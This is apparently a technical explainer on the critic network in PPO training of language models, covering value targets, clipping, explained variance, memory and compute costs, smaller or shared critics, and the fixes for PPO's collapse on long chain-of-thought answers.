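However, the reward model has learned to score only finished answers, because its training uses the output at the end-of-sequence token and ignores the outputs at all other tokens. For one summary, Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model output 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token but −4.87 after the first token. Near the end, it output −1.83 after the word "alone" and 0.24 after the question mark that followed. They found that the outputs before the end were almost always negative for all their policies and reward models.

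A critic initialised from this reward model makes the same predictions at first. At $\lambda = 0$ it would give the question mark a credit of 0.24 − (−1.83) = 2.07, even though it has not been trained to score unfinished summaries. Its outputs become forecasts of the final score only through training on the policy's own answers.

When the reward comes from an automatic check, there is no reward model to copy, so the critic usually starts from the same checkpoint as the policy, with a new value head. *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to PPO in NVIDIA's training library, gives the critic the same architecture and tokenizer as the policy. In an example run in nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, which closely follows verl's documentation, both networks start from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

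The trunk of such a critic can already process the text, but the head's weights are random. Huang and colleagues drew the weights for their reward models' heads from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. If the entries of the hidden state have a typical size of about 1, the head's outputs then vary around zero by about 1. This matters little for a reward model, because it finishes training before anyone uses it, but a critic with such a head would start with errors as large as the entire reward for a correct answer.

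### One training iteration

In NeMo RL, one iteration with a separate critic runs as follows.

1. The policy writes a batch of answers. The guide's configuration takes 32 prompts and samples 16 answers to each, which makes 512 rollouts.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer. A reward model's score means little if the answer has no end-of-sequence token, so Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1.
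3. The critic runs once over each answer. The program stores the prediction for every prefix as $V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$.
4. The policy computes the log probability of each token it wrote, for PPO's ratio and any KL penalty.
5. The backward pass of GAE gives an advantage and a training target for every token. Both stay fixed for the rest of the iteration.
6. The critic takes a gradient step towards the targets.
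7. The policy takes a gradient step on the clipped objective.

NeMo RL's configuration repeats the last two steps four times before sampling new answers. By default, verl makes one pass over each batch, but a pass can contain several gradient steps. The nano-verl example divides each batch of 256 prompts into mini-batches of 64, so each pass contains four gradient steps.

NeMo RL updates the critic before the policy, a convention that NVIDIA attributes to verl. Other implementations may do the reverse. If the critic and policy are separate networks, the order does not matter within an iteration, because the advantages are already fixed and neither update uses the other network's new weights. If they share a trunk, a single step on the combined loss updates both.

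The critic should make its predictions before it learns from the batch. If the program trained the critic first and then recomputed the predictions, the prediction for an early prefix would depend partly on the reward of the answer that followed it, which would break the condition in the baseline proof. In the extreme case, a critic that had memorised the batch would predict every answer's reward exactly, so at $\lambda = 1$ all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

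### The target and the loss

The critic's target is the advantage before normalisation plus the old prediction:

$$G_t = \hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} + V_{\text{old}}(s_t).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's target is the reward received from that point on, which is 1 for all four prefixes in the earlier four-token example. At $\lambda = 0$ the targets in that example are 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. Each of the first three is the critic's old prediction for the prefix one token longer, and only the last contains the reward.

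At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward has a weight of 0.6% in the critic's target for a prefix with 101 tokens still to come. The critic therefore learns about early prefixes mostly from its own later predictions. For this reason, NeMo RL lets developers set one $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and another for the policy's advantages, an option that came from work on long answers.

The usual loss is the squared error:

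$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right].$$

Squared error is suitable because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the targets. If 30% of the continuations of a prefix earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the expected squared error of a prediction $v$ is $0.3(1-v)^2 + 0.7v^2$. This is lowest at $v = 0.3$, which is the value of the prefix.

Many implementations also clip the loss, in analogy with PPO's clipped objective. The clipped prediction $V_{\text{clip}}$ is the new prediction, limited to the interval from $V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon_v$ to $V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon_v$. The loss for each prefix becomes

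$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\left((V_\phi - G)^2,\; (V_{\text{clip}} - G)^2\right).$$

For a prefix with an old prediction of 0.3, a target of 1 and $\epsilon_v = 0.2$, the loss falls as usual while the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the clipped term is larger than the unclipped term and stays constant, so this prefix contributes no further gradient on this batch. If other updates have lowered the prediction to 0, the unclipped term is larger and its gradient moves the prediction back up.

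Huang and colleagues used $\epsilon_v = 0.2$. NeMo RL leaves value clipping off by default but sets $\epsilon_v$ to 0.2 in its reference configuration. The policy's $\epsilon$ limits a ratio of probabilities, but $\epsilon_v$ is in units of reward, so its effect depends on the reward scale. NeMo RL's configuration rescales rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, which a prediction needs about ten batches to cross. Huang and colleagues' critic starts much further from its targets and needs about 28 batches to rise from −4.87 to 0.65 in steps of 0.2, still a small part of the roughly 1,950 batches in their full run.

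Both implementations also multiply the critic's loss by a coefficient, 0.1 for Huang and colleagues and 0.4 in NeMo RL's configuration. This is the $c$ that balances the two tasks when the networks share a trunk. It matters much less when they are separate, because the usual optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which largely cancels a constant factor.

### Learning rates and warm-up

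Stiennon and colleagues started PPO with a learning rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for their 1.3-billion-parameter model and $7 \times 10^{-6}$ for the larger one. Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for all model sizes and for supervised training, reward model training and PPO, to make the results easier to reproduce. Both groups lowered the rate linearly during PPO.

Current libraries start with a lower learning rate and keep it constant. verl's *Config Explanation* gives a default of $10^{-6}$ for the policy, and NeMo RL's example uses $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic. According to NVIDIA, the critic's rate is typically higher than the policy's. This makes sense because the critic has to learn a new task and then keep up with a changing policy, and its mistakes do not directly damage the model's writing.

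"Warm-up" refers to two different settings. Learning-rate warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. NeMo RL's example does this for the critic over the first 10 iterations, while verl's default for the policy does not. Critic warm-up trains only the critic for some steps, so that the policy's first updates do not depend on an untrained head's predictions. It is off by default in NeMo RL, but the guide's example sets it to 10 steps.

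Critic warm-up takes compute because the policy still has to write answers and the program still has to score them. With 512 rollouts per step, 10 steps of warm-up use 5,120 answers without training the policy. Value pretraining, a longer version of warm-up, later became one of the remedies for failures on long answers.

### Explained variance

The critic's loss alone does not show how good its predictions are, because it depends on the scale of the rewards and on how unpredictable they are. Training programs therefore often report the explained variance,

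$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)},$$

where both variances run over all the prefixes in a batch. It equals 1 if the predictions match the targets exactly and 0 if the critic predicts the same number everywhere. It is negative if subtracting the predictions makes the targets vary more.

Suppose four prefixes have targets of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the critic predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The targets have a variance of 0.25. The errors are 0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.10, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6. If every prediction were 0.3 higher, the average squared error would rise from 0.10 to 0.19, but the explained variance would still be 0.6. Explained variance ignores a constant error, so it helps to compare the average prediction with the average target as well, and NeMo RL logs both.

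A high explained variance does not guarantee useful credit for individual tokens. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A critic predicts 0.9 throughout every answer to an easy prompt and 0.1 throughout every answer to a hard one. If all answers have the same length and $\lambda = 1$, the targets have a variance of 0.25 and the errors a variance of 0.09, so the explained variance is 0.64. Yet every token in an answer still gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. From the prompt alone, no critic could score above 0.64, because the remaining variation comes from tokens not yet sampled.

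Explained variance also depends on the $\lambda$ used to compute the targets. At $\lambda = 0$, a critic that assigned each prompt an arbitrary constant would match its own targets at every token except the last. In long answers its explained variance would be close to 1, even though its predictions were unrelated to the reward. Explained variance is therefore comparable only between runs that compute the targets in the same way, and it is most informative at $\lambda = 1$, where the targets are observed rewards.

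## What a critic adds in memory and compute, and how the bill can be cut

A critic as large as the policy is a second large network to store, run and train. It doubles the memory that holds the parameters and the optimiser's data about them, but in measured runs total memory rose by about 20% to 55%. The common view that a critic doubles memory, expressed in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) as "essentially doubling the memory footprint", is therefore true of only part of the total. The time per training step rose by 3% to about 30% in measured runs.

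### Memory for the parameters

In the usual form of mixed-precision training, every trained parameter takes 16 bytes. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, and its gradient takes another 2. The Adam optimiser adds 12 more for three 32-bit values: a copy of the parameter, which keeps small updates from being lost to rounding, and running averages of the gradient and of its square. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For networks with 7 billion parameters, this gives the following totals.

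| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |

The four networks need 252 GB, or 140 GB without the critic, so the critic multiplies the total by 1.8. If an automatic check replaces the reward model and there is no KL penalty, the totals are 224 GB with the critic and 112 GB without it. The claim that a critic doubles memory is therefore exact for many current reasoning set-ups and slightly too high for the classic four-network one.

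A critic's memory burden is especially large for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Hou and colleagues' method helped to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token. A critic of the same design would need only as much compute per token as a 40-billion-parameter network, but its parameters and optimiser data would take up 12 terabytes.

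This count leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the training program stores during the forward pass to compute gradients later. Their size depends on the network and the number of tokens in the batch. The policy and the critic can train one after the other and use the same space for activations, so a critic need not add much to peak memory use. The policy also needs a cache of data about earlier tokens while it generates text, but the critic does not. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated that full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would take 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations, even with one answer at a time. They scaled these figures up from smaller runs because the full run was too expensive.

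Developers also usually split a network across several GPUs, which is called sharding. ZeRO, a widely used sharding method, splits only Adam's 12 bytes per parameter at stage 1, while stage 3 also splits the parameters and gradients. With stage 3, a 7-billion-parameter critic takes up 14 GB on each of eight GPUs, or less than 2 GB on each of 64. The total memory stays the same, and the GPUs have to exchange more data. Another method, offloading, moves a network to the computer's ordinary memory when it isn't in use, such as the critic while the policy is generating text. This frees GPU memory, but the transfers take time.

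### From operations to elapsed time

If the policy and the critic each have $N$ parameters, a forward pass through either takes about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass takes about $4N$, so an update, which needs both passes, takes about $6N$. The critic uses $2N$ to predict the values and $6N$ to train on the same tokens, which adds about $8N$. The policy uses $2N$ to generate the tokens, $2N$ to compute their log probabilities and $6N$ for its update, or about $10N$ in total.

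If the policy and the critic are the only two networks, the critic raises the operation count from $10N$ to $18N$, or by 80%. If a reward model and a reference model each add one forward pass, the critic raises the count from $14N$ to $22N$, or by 57%. Training repeatedly on the same batch brings the increase closer to 100%. With four passes, as in NVIDIA's example configuration, the policy needs $28N$ operations and the critic $26N$.

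But the number of operations is a poor guide to how long they take. The policy generates its answers one token at a time, and the GPU has to reread the network's weights from memory for each token, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. Once an answer is complete, a network can process all its tokens in parallel, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. The critic only processes complete answers, so all of its $8N$ operations run in this more efficient way.

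Suppose that without a critic, generation takes a share $g$ of the GPU time, and that the critic multiplies the time for everything else by $m$. The total then rises by

$$(1-g)(m-1).$$

If generation takes 80% of the time and the critic doubles the rest, the total rises by 20%, or by 50% if generation takes only half. These figures are illustrative, but a large share for generation is realistic. In one of Santacroce and colleagues' 2023 runs, which trained small add-on matrices instead of the full networks, running the models took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds per answer, and updating the policy and the critic took only 1.5.

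### Measured costs

*Lean and Mean* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison, running PPO and GRPO on the same eight A100 GPUs. Two other papers measure how much PPO saves without a full-sized critic. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) merges the critic into the policy, and *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with two small critics. The table converts their savings into the extra resources the full critic uses.

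| Comparison | Policy | Extra memory with a full critic | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against GRPO (Huang, Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 4% |
| PPO against GRPO (Huang, Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 23% | 21% |
| PPO against a merged policy and critic (Liang and colleagues) | Qwen models, 1.5B to 14B | 33% (range 18–55%) | 30% (range 29–31%) |
| PPO against two small critics (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3 models | 25% | About 2.5% |

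The byte count predicts the absolute increase in memory quite well. A critic with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, or 16 GB on each of eight GPUs with stage 3 sharding. Huang, Wang and colleagues measured 79.0 GB per GPU for PPO and 64.4 GB for GRPO, a difference of 14.6 GB. The relative increase is small because GRPO already needs 64 GB per GPU, of which the policy's parameters, gradients and optimiser data should account for only 16 GB.

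The times are harder to interpret. GRPO sampled five answers per prompt in these runs, so its time includes some of the extra text generation that critic-free methods need. ReMax, a critic-free method that uses the reward of one additional answer as its baseline, took 44 seconds per step with the 3-billion-parameter model, almost twice as long as PPO. With the larger model, it was slightly faster than PPO. Such irregular differences probably come more from the implementation than from the algorithms.

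The large gap between the last two rows is probably due to the different tasks. Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, so generating the answers took up most of each training step, which lasted about 800 seconds. Liang and colleagues trained agents that issue short commands and receive text in return. These agents generate few tokens, but both networks must still process the whole history of the interaction, so the critic accounts for a larger share of the time.

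Running short of memory can also slow training. PPO with the 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on Huang, Wang and colleagues' GPUs with stage 1 sharding, so they had to switch to stage 3, which requires more communication. A critic slightly too large for the available memory may force the developer to use smaller batches or buy more GPUs, even though one that just fits might add little time.

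### The extra answers that critic-free methods need

GRPO needs several answers per prompt for its baseline, so the compute a critic adds should be compared with the compute for extra answers. Generating and training on one more answer takes $10N$ operations per token, while running and training a critic on an existing answer takes $8N$. The difference in time is much larger, because generating an answer is slow. If the critic adds 20% to the time per answer, it saves time overall only if it reduces the number of answers needed for the same result by more than 17%. If it adds 30%, the threshold is 23%. Comparisons in GPU-hours are needed to test whether a critic achieves this.

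The policy trains on every answer in a group, so the answers beyond the first should not be counted as overhead. Hou and colleagues used 128 answers per batch both with a critic and with GRPO. The GRPO batches covered fewer prompts, with eight answers to each of 16, while the critic batches had one answer to each of 128. Training with a critic can also use several answers per prompt, as in NVIDIA's PPO example, which samples 16.

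The clearest waste in GRPO comes from groups whose answers all earn the same reward, because they provide no learning signal. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct 43% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 for this prompt would still give the first token of each correct answer an advantage of 0.1 at $\lambda = 1$. This signal is weak, but over many prompts rare failures with an advantage of −0.9 balance it.

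Groups also cause delays when answers take very different amounts of time. An agent may finish one attempt at a programming task in a few minutes and need far longer for another, but GRPO cannot compute any advantages until the slowest attempt ends. Hou and colleagues' method sends each attempt to training as soon as it finishes.

Dropping the critic does not make groups unavoidable, though. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, train without a critic on one answer per prompt by remembering how the policy did on that prompt before. The program stores a weighted count of successes, $\alpha$, and of failures, $\beta$, and uses

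$$\hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

as the baseline. With six successes and two failures on record, $\hat v$ is 0.75, so a success earns an advantage of 0.25 and a failure −0.75 (before normalisation). Older results lose 12.5% of their weight with every new version of the policy, so after ten versions they count for only about a quarter as much.

This method provides a baseline from single answers without a critic, and it takes almost no memory or compute during training. But the prompts must come up repeatedly, and the developer has to generate some answers beforehand to fill the initial record. All the tokens of an answer also receive the same advantage, as with GRPO, so the method can't assign credit to individual tokens.

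### A critic smaller than the policy

The critic need not be as large as the policy, and InstructGPT's was much smaller. The memory and compute a critic needs fall in proportion to its number of parameters. If the policy and critic are the only networks, a critic a quarter of the policy's size adds 25% to the parameter memory, instead of the 100% added by a critic of equal size. But a small critic has to predict how well a larger policy will complete an answer that the critic might not be able to write itself.

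Liu and colleagues tested critics of different sizes with Qwen3 models on mathematics. With a 0.6-billion-parameter critic, an 8-billion-parameter policy improved on its starting accuracy, but less than with a critic of its own size. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but could not reliably guide a 14-billion-parameter one, while a 4-billion-parameter critic could. The minimum critic size therefore seems to grow with the size of the policy.

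Their method, AsyPPO, trains two small critics and averages their predictions. If the errors of each critic have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

A second critic halves the variance if its errors are unrelated to the first critic's, but adds nothing if the two are identical. When both critics started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same answers, their predictions were almost identical, and the pair was hardly better than one. AsyPPO therefore trains both critics on every prompt but gives each a different half of the answers to each prompt, which makes their predictions differ noticeably. Trained this way, two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Using more than two brought no comparable further gain.

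With a 14-billion-parameter policy and no networks besides the critic, replacing the full critic with two of 1.7 billion parameters each should reduce parameter memory by 38%, from 448 GB to 278 GB. The researchers report a smaller fall in peak memory, 20%, probably because activations and generation still take up space. The critics' operations fall by about 85%, since the two together have a quarter of the full critic's parameters and each trains on half of the data. This saved only about 20 seconds per step, so in runs with long answers the main reason to shrink the critic is to save memory.

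AsyPPO outperformed ordinary PPO by about 3% with policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but this does not show that small critics are better than large ones, because the method also uses the disagreement between its critics to change how the policy is trained. It sets the advantage to zero at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn there, and excludes the 20% where they disagree most from a bonus for varied next-token choices. Accuracy kept rising when the researchers increased the size of the two critics from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and they recommend using the largest critics that fit in memory.

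AsyPPO also needs the policy to generate several answers per prompt, because the critics divide them among themselves. In the experiments, 32 per prompt worked well. The experiments cover only one family of models and answers of up to 8,192 tokens, so the minimum critic size could be different for longer answers.

### One trunk with separate adapters

Santacroce and colleagues kept the critic at full size but shared most of its weights with the other networks. Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of rank 16 have about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Because the shared weights are frozen, they take up 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

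With LoRA but no sharing, PPO still keeps four copies of the trunk. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, these took 53 GB, close to the 56 GB calculated from the byte count for four frozen networks. Two of the copies are unnecessary, because switching off the policy's adapters recovers the reference model, and switching off the critic's adapters recovers the reward model it started from. Removing them alone saved about 20% of the memory without reducing quality.

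Hydra-PPO reduces the remaining two trunks to one. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer trains a single network with two heads, one for writing text and one for scoring answers. During PPO, this network has one set of adapters for the policy and another for the critic, and with both switched off it serves as the reference and reward models. The models' memory fell from 53 GB to 16 GB. The researchers used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one, and the time per answer fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds. Most of this speedup came from the larger batch, so a developer who already has memory to spare would gain less.

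Since the trunk is frozen and each adapter set receives only its own gradient, the critic's updates cannot change the policy's weights. The researchers also tried a single set of adapters for both tasks, which saved another 1.6 GB and 1.5 seconds per answer but made the model much worse. When GPT-4 compared the answers of five models on four datasets, the version with shared adapters had an average win rate of 46.5%, against 55.5% for Hydra-PPO and 48.5% for the model from which its training started. It did worst on questions from Stack Exchange, where the policy learned to repeat its answers.

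Even with separate adapters, sharing the trunk sometimes reduced quality. On the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, Hydra-PPO scored 52.3%, against 56.6% for PPO with unshared trunks. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity for both tasks. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama, Hydra-PPO did better, by 55.5% to 50.7%, possibly because joint training had produced a better reward model. They did not compare either method with full training of all weights, so the results do not show how much LoRA itself reduces quality.

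### One model for both tasks

Liang and colleagues go further and train one set of weights for both tasks. Their method, SAPO, doesn't even add a value head. It reserves two entries in the vocabulary, $w^+$ and $w^-$, which the policy can never choose as tokens, and computes the value from the difference between their logits after a context $c$:

$$v(c) = \frac{z_{w^+}(c) - z_{w^-}(c)}{\tau_v},$$

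where $\tau_v$ is a constant that sets the scale. A single pass over an agent's history then gives both the token probabilities and the values. The separate critic's forward pass, backward pass and optimiser data all disappear.

One would expect the policy and critic tasks to interfere, since shared adapters failed in Hydra-PPO and Stiennon and colleagues got better results with a separate critic. SAPO may limit this interference by dividing the critic's targets by the maximum reward. If the maximum is 10, the required logit differences are a tenth as large. Liang and colleagues found that this improved performance, and they suggest that large differences would distort the pretrained model's logits.

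SAPO also trains the same readout at a second position. Before each of the agent's turns, the readout predicts $V$, the value of the history so far. After the turn, it predicts $Q$, the value once the response is known. The target for $Q$ is the reward for the turn plus the old prediction of $Q$ after the next turn. Only $V$ is used to compute the advantages, so errors in $Q$ do not affect them directly. But both predictions use the same two logits, so training $Q$ can improve $V$, and the results were consistently worse without this training.

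SAPO matched the success rate of PPO with a separate critic while reducing peak memory by 24.8% and the time per iteration by 23.1%. The time saving hardly varied between models, but the memory saving ranged from 15% to 36%. The tests used two text environments, the household tasks of ALFWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The results show that sharing all weights can work, but it may not work as well for long mathematical answers.

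The saving also makes credit coarser, because SAPO computes one advantage per turn and gives it to every token of that turn. If an agent reasons well and then issues the wrong command in the same turn, the reasoning gets the same advantage as the command. A task that consists of one long answer would have only one turn, and the value before it would be a baseline for the prompt alone.

### A value model trained once

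A frozen critic needs no gradients or optimiser data, so its memory falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 2, and its compute from $8N$ to $2N$. But the correct predictions change as the policy improves, and a frozen critic cannot learn from the new answers. Two groups tried to solve this by giving the critic examples of the policy's work as an additional input.

Huang, Wang and colleagues call their version decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO). Before reinforcement learning starts, they train a global value model on scored answers from several policies. The model predicts $Q$, the expected reward after each token. Its input includes a sample of question–answer pairs from the policy being evaluated, which indicate how capable that policy is. The value model stays fixed during reinforcement learning. DVPO normalises its prediction for each token over the batch and uses the result as that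 token's advantage, so this stage needs no separate reward model.

By the byte count, DVPO needs 20 bytes per parameter, 44% less than the 36 that PPO needs with four networks. Measured memory fell by 23% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 34% for the 3-billion-parameter one, and time per step fell by 32% and 43% respectively. The first version of the paper gives a memory reduction of 40% in its abstract and about 50% in its discussion, while the revised version gives 30–40%. Both versions use the same measurements, and only the smaller model's 34% falls within the revised range; neither model reaches the first version's figures. DVPO's memory use is close to GRPO's, as expected, since both train only the policy network.

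The paper also claims that DVPO needs fewer steps, for example 810 instead of 1,250 with the 8-billion-parameter model. This comparison is weak because the curves show the reward model's score for PPO but the value model's own score for DVPO. The benchmark results are more informative. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, DVPO scored 11.8 and PPO 11.7 with the larger model, and 15.1 and 13.5 with the smaller one. On this evidence, the frozen value model did not reduce quality in training from human preferences.

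If $Q$ is used without subtracting the value of the prefix, then once an answer has gone wrong, even a sensible next token has a low $Q$ and therefore a negative advantage. By the earlier proof about baselines, this adds noise but no bias, provided that $Q$ is exact. Errors in $Q$ are more serious. In PPO at a high $\lambda$, the reward model's score for the finished answer still corrects the critic's mistakes, but DVPO's advantages contain no observed reward, so the policy can exploit errors in $Q$. The value models were far from exact, ranking the better of two answers to the same question higher in only 64% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

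Huang, Wang and colleagues justify freezing the value model with a proof that a frozen value model is equivalent to a frozen reward model, up to the errors of each. The proof assumes that training produces no new information about the true reward. This is reasonable when the reward comes from a fixed model of human preferences, but not when mathematical answers are checked automatically. The check shows whether each new answer is correct, and a frozen value model is not updated with these results, which are the most reliable information available.

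*V0* (2026) presents a value model that takes as input a new prompt and a list of earlier prompts with the rewards the policy earned on them. It doesn't need to be trained on these results. According to *V0.5* (2026), a language model first converts the prompts into vectors, and an adapter compresses them. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of examples, then estimates the probability that the policy will succeed on the new prompt. When the policy improves, the developer replaces the list with more recent results, which changes the predictions without changing the value model's weights.

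However, V0 predicts a value only for the prompt, before the policy has written anything. It can therefore replace the group average in GRPO, and the follow-up work combines its estimate with a few sampled answers. In both cases, every token of an answer still gets the same credit. *V0* leaves predictions for individual tokens to future work.

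## Why long answers broke the standard recipe, and how λ was adapted

PPO's usual settings, a critic copied from the reward model and $\lambda = 0.95$, come from work on simulated robots and from training on human feedback, where answers are fairly short. A model trained to reason may write thousands of tokens of attempts and checks before its final answer, which researchers call a long chain of thought. Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance tried the usual settings for this kind of training in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on a few dozen examples of the answer format, then trained it on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model got worse from the start, and its answers became much shorter. It scored 5.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while a model trained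 with GRPO scored 35.8% with the same context limit of 8,000 tokens.

The automatic check looked only at the final answer, so it did not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and traced the failure to the critic's starting weights and to the way the final reward shrinks over a long response.

### A critic that undervalues unfinished answers

A reward model learns to score only finished answers, so its scores for early prefixes tend to be too low. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model therefore predicts that value will rise with most tokens, whatever those tokens are. The TD residuals are then mostly positive, and GAE adds them up. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against position and found the largest upward bias at the earliest tokens. They concluded that the policy came to favour early tokens and therefore wrote shorter answers.

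A small calculation suggests more specifically how the critic's poor starting weights could shorten answers. Suppose the critic's predictions climb steadily from −4 to 0 over 1,000 tokens, reaching −2 halfway. If the policy stops there with a wrong answer, the last token's advantage is −1 − (−2) = +1. If it continues, the next token's advantage is the predicted rise of 0.004 per token summed over roughly 20 tokens, which is only 0.08. Stopping therefore gets far more credit, although it guarantees a failure. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy would have no such incentive, because continuing would earn +1 if the answer later failed and +3 if it succeeded. The poor starting weights therefore do the most harm when $\lambda$ is low.

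The remedy is value pretraining, in which the policy stays fixed and writes answers while the critic learns to predict their actual rewards until its loss levels off. In the experiment, the loss first fell quickly, as the critic's outputs moved into the right range, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues believe that in this slow phase, which a short warm-up would miss, the critic learns which tokens are useful. With a pretrained critic, answer length no longer collapsed.

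After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% with 100, but 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the critic overfitted in the 150-step run. However, one year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the five-point drop could be due to chance.

### The fading reward

In GAE, the weight of the final reward in a token's advantage is $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens after it. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is about 0.006 for 100 tokens and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for 1,000. An early token's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions at the next few dozen tokens.

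If the critic's training targets use the same $\lambda$, the reward fades from them too. What the critic learns from the reward then has to spread backwards over many updates, roughly 20 tokens at a time, though similarities between prefixes can speed this up. An initial error at the start of a long answer can therefore persist for a long time. Yuan and colleagues add that these targets shift whenever the critic changes, which tends to make training unstable.

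They therefore use two values of $\lambda$, a method they call decoupled GAE. The critic's target uses $\lambda = 1$, so the target for every prefix is the reward the answer earned. The policy's advantages keep a lower $\lambda$, such as 0.95. They reason that a critic trained by regression can average out noisy targets, whereas noise in the policy gradient slows learning more. Early tokens still receive almost none of the observed reward directly. These tokens get credit for the change in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, but the critic is now trained on observed rewards.

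The paper includes a derivation meant to show that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy gradient. The derivation only removes the baseline term, $-V(s_t)$. Errors in the remaining bootstrapped predictions still cause bias, so decoupling helps to the extent that it makes the critic more accurate.

Together, the two remedies make up value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%. With a longer limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, which combines the gains from the method and the longer limit. VC-PPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming problems, so VC-PPO's advantage was limited to mathematics, the subject of most of the training data.

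Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. The AIME scores were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Their test of VC-PPO without decoupling also scored 29.4% on AIME, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, the test is evidence that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$, but not that the critic needs a higher one.

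### Matching λ to the length

A fixed $\lambda$ looks ahead by about the same number of tokens in every answer, roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same ByteDance group, made this distance proportional to the answer's length $L$. The weights of the TD residuals add up to $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda)$ if one ignores the end of the answer. Setting this sum equal to $\alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses, gives

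$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward's weight at the first token is then approximately

$$\lambda^{L} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which no longer depends on the length. Wei and colleagues, who tested several settings, give this weight as 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$. VAPO itself used $\alpha = 0.05$, for which the weight is only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The table compares both ends of this range with a fixed $\lambda$.

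| Answer length | Reward weight at the first token, fixed λ = 0.95 | λ at α = 0.05 | Reward weight at the first token, α = 0.05 | λ at α = 1.5 | Reward weight at the first token, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9933 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.98 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.99933 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10⁻²²³ | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.999933 | 0.51 |

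VAPO's look-ahead distance is 5% of the answer's length, or 500 tokens out of 10,000, so the reward does not carry back to the start of the answer and the early tokens still depend on the critic. For answers shorter than 400 tokens, VAPO relies on the critic's later predictions more than the fixed setting does. At $\alpha = 1.5$, by contrast, about half of the reward's weight reaches the first token, and the method comes close to $\lambda = 1$.

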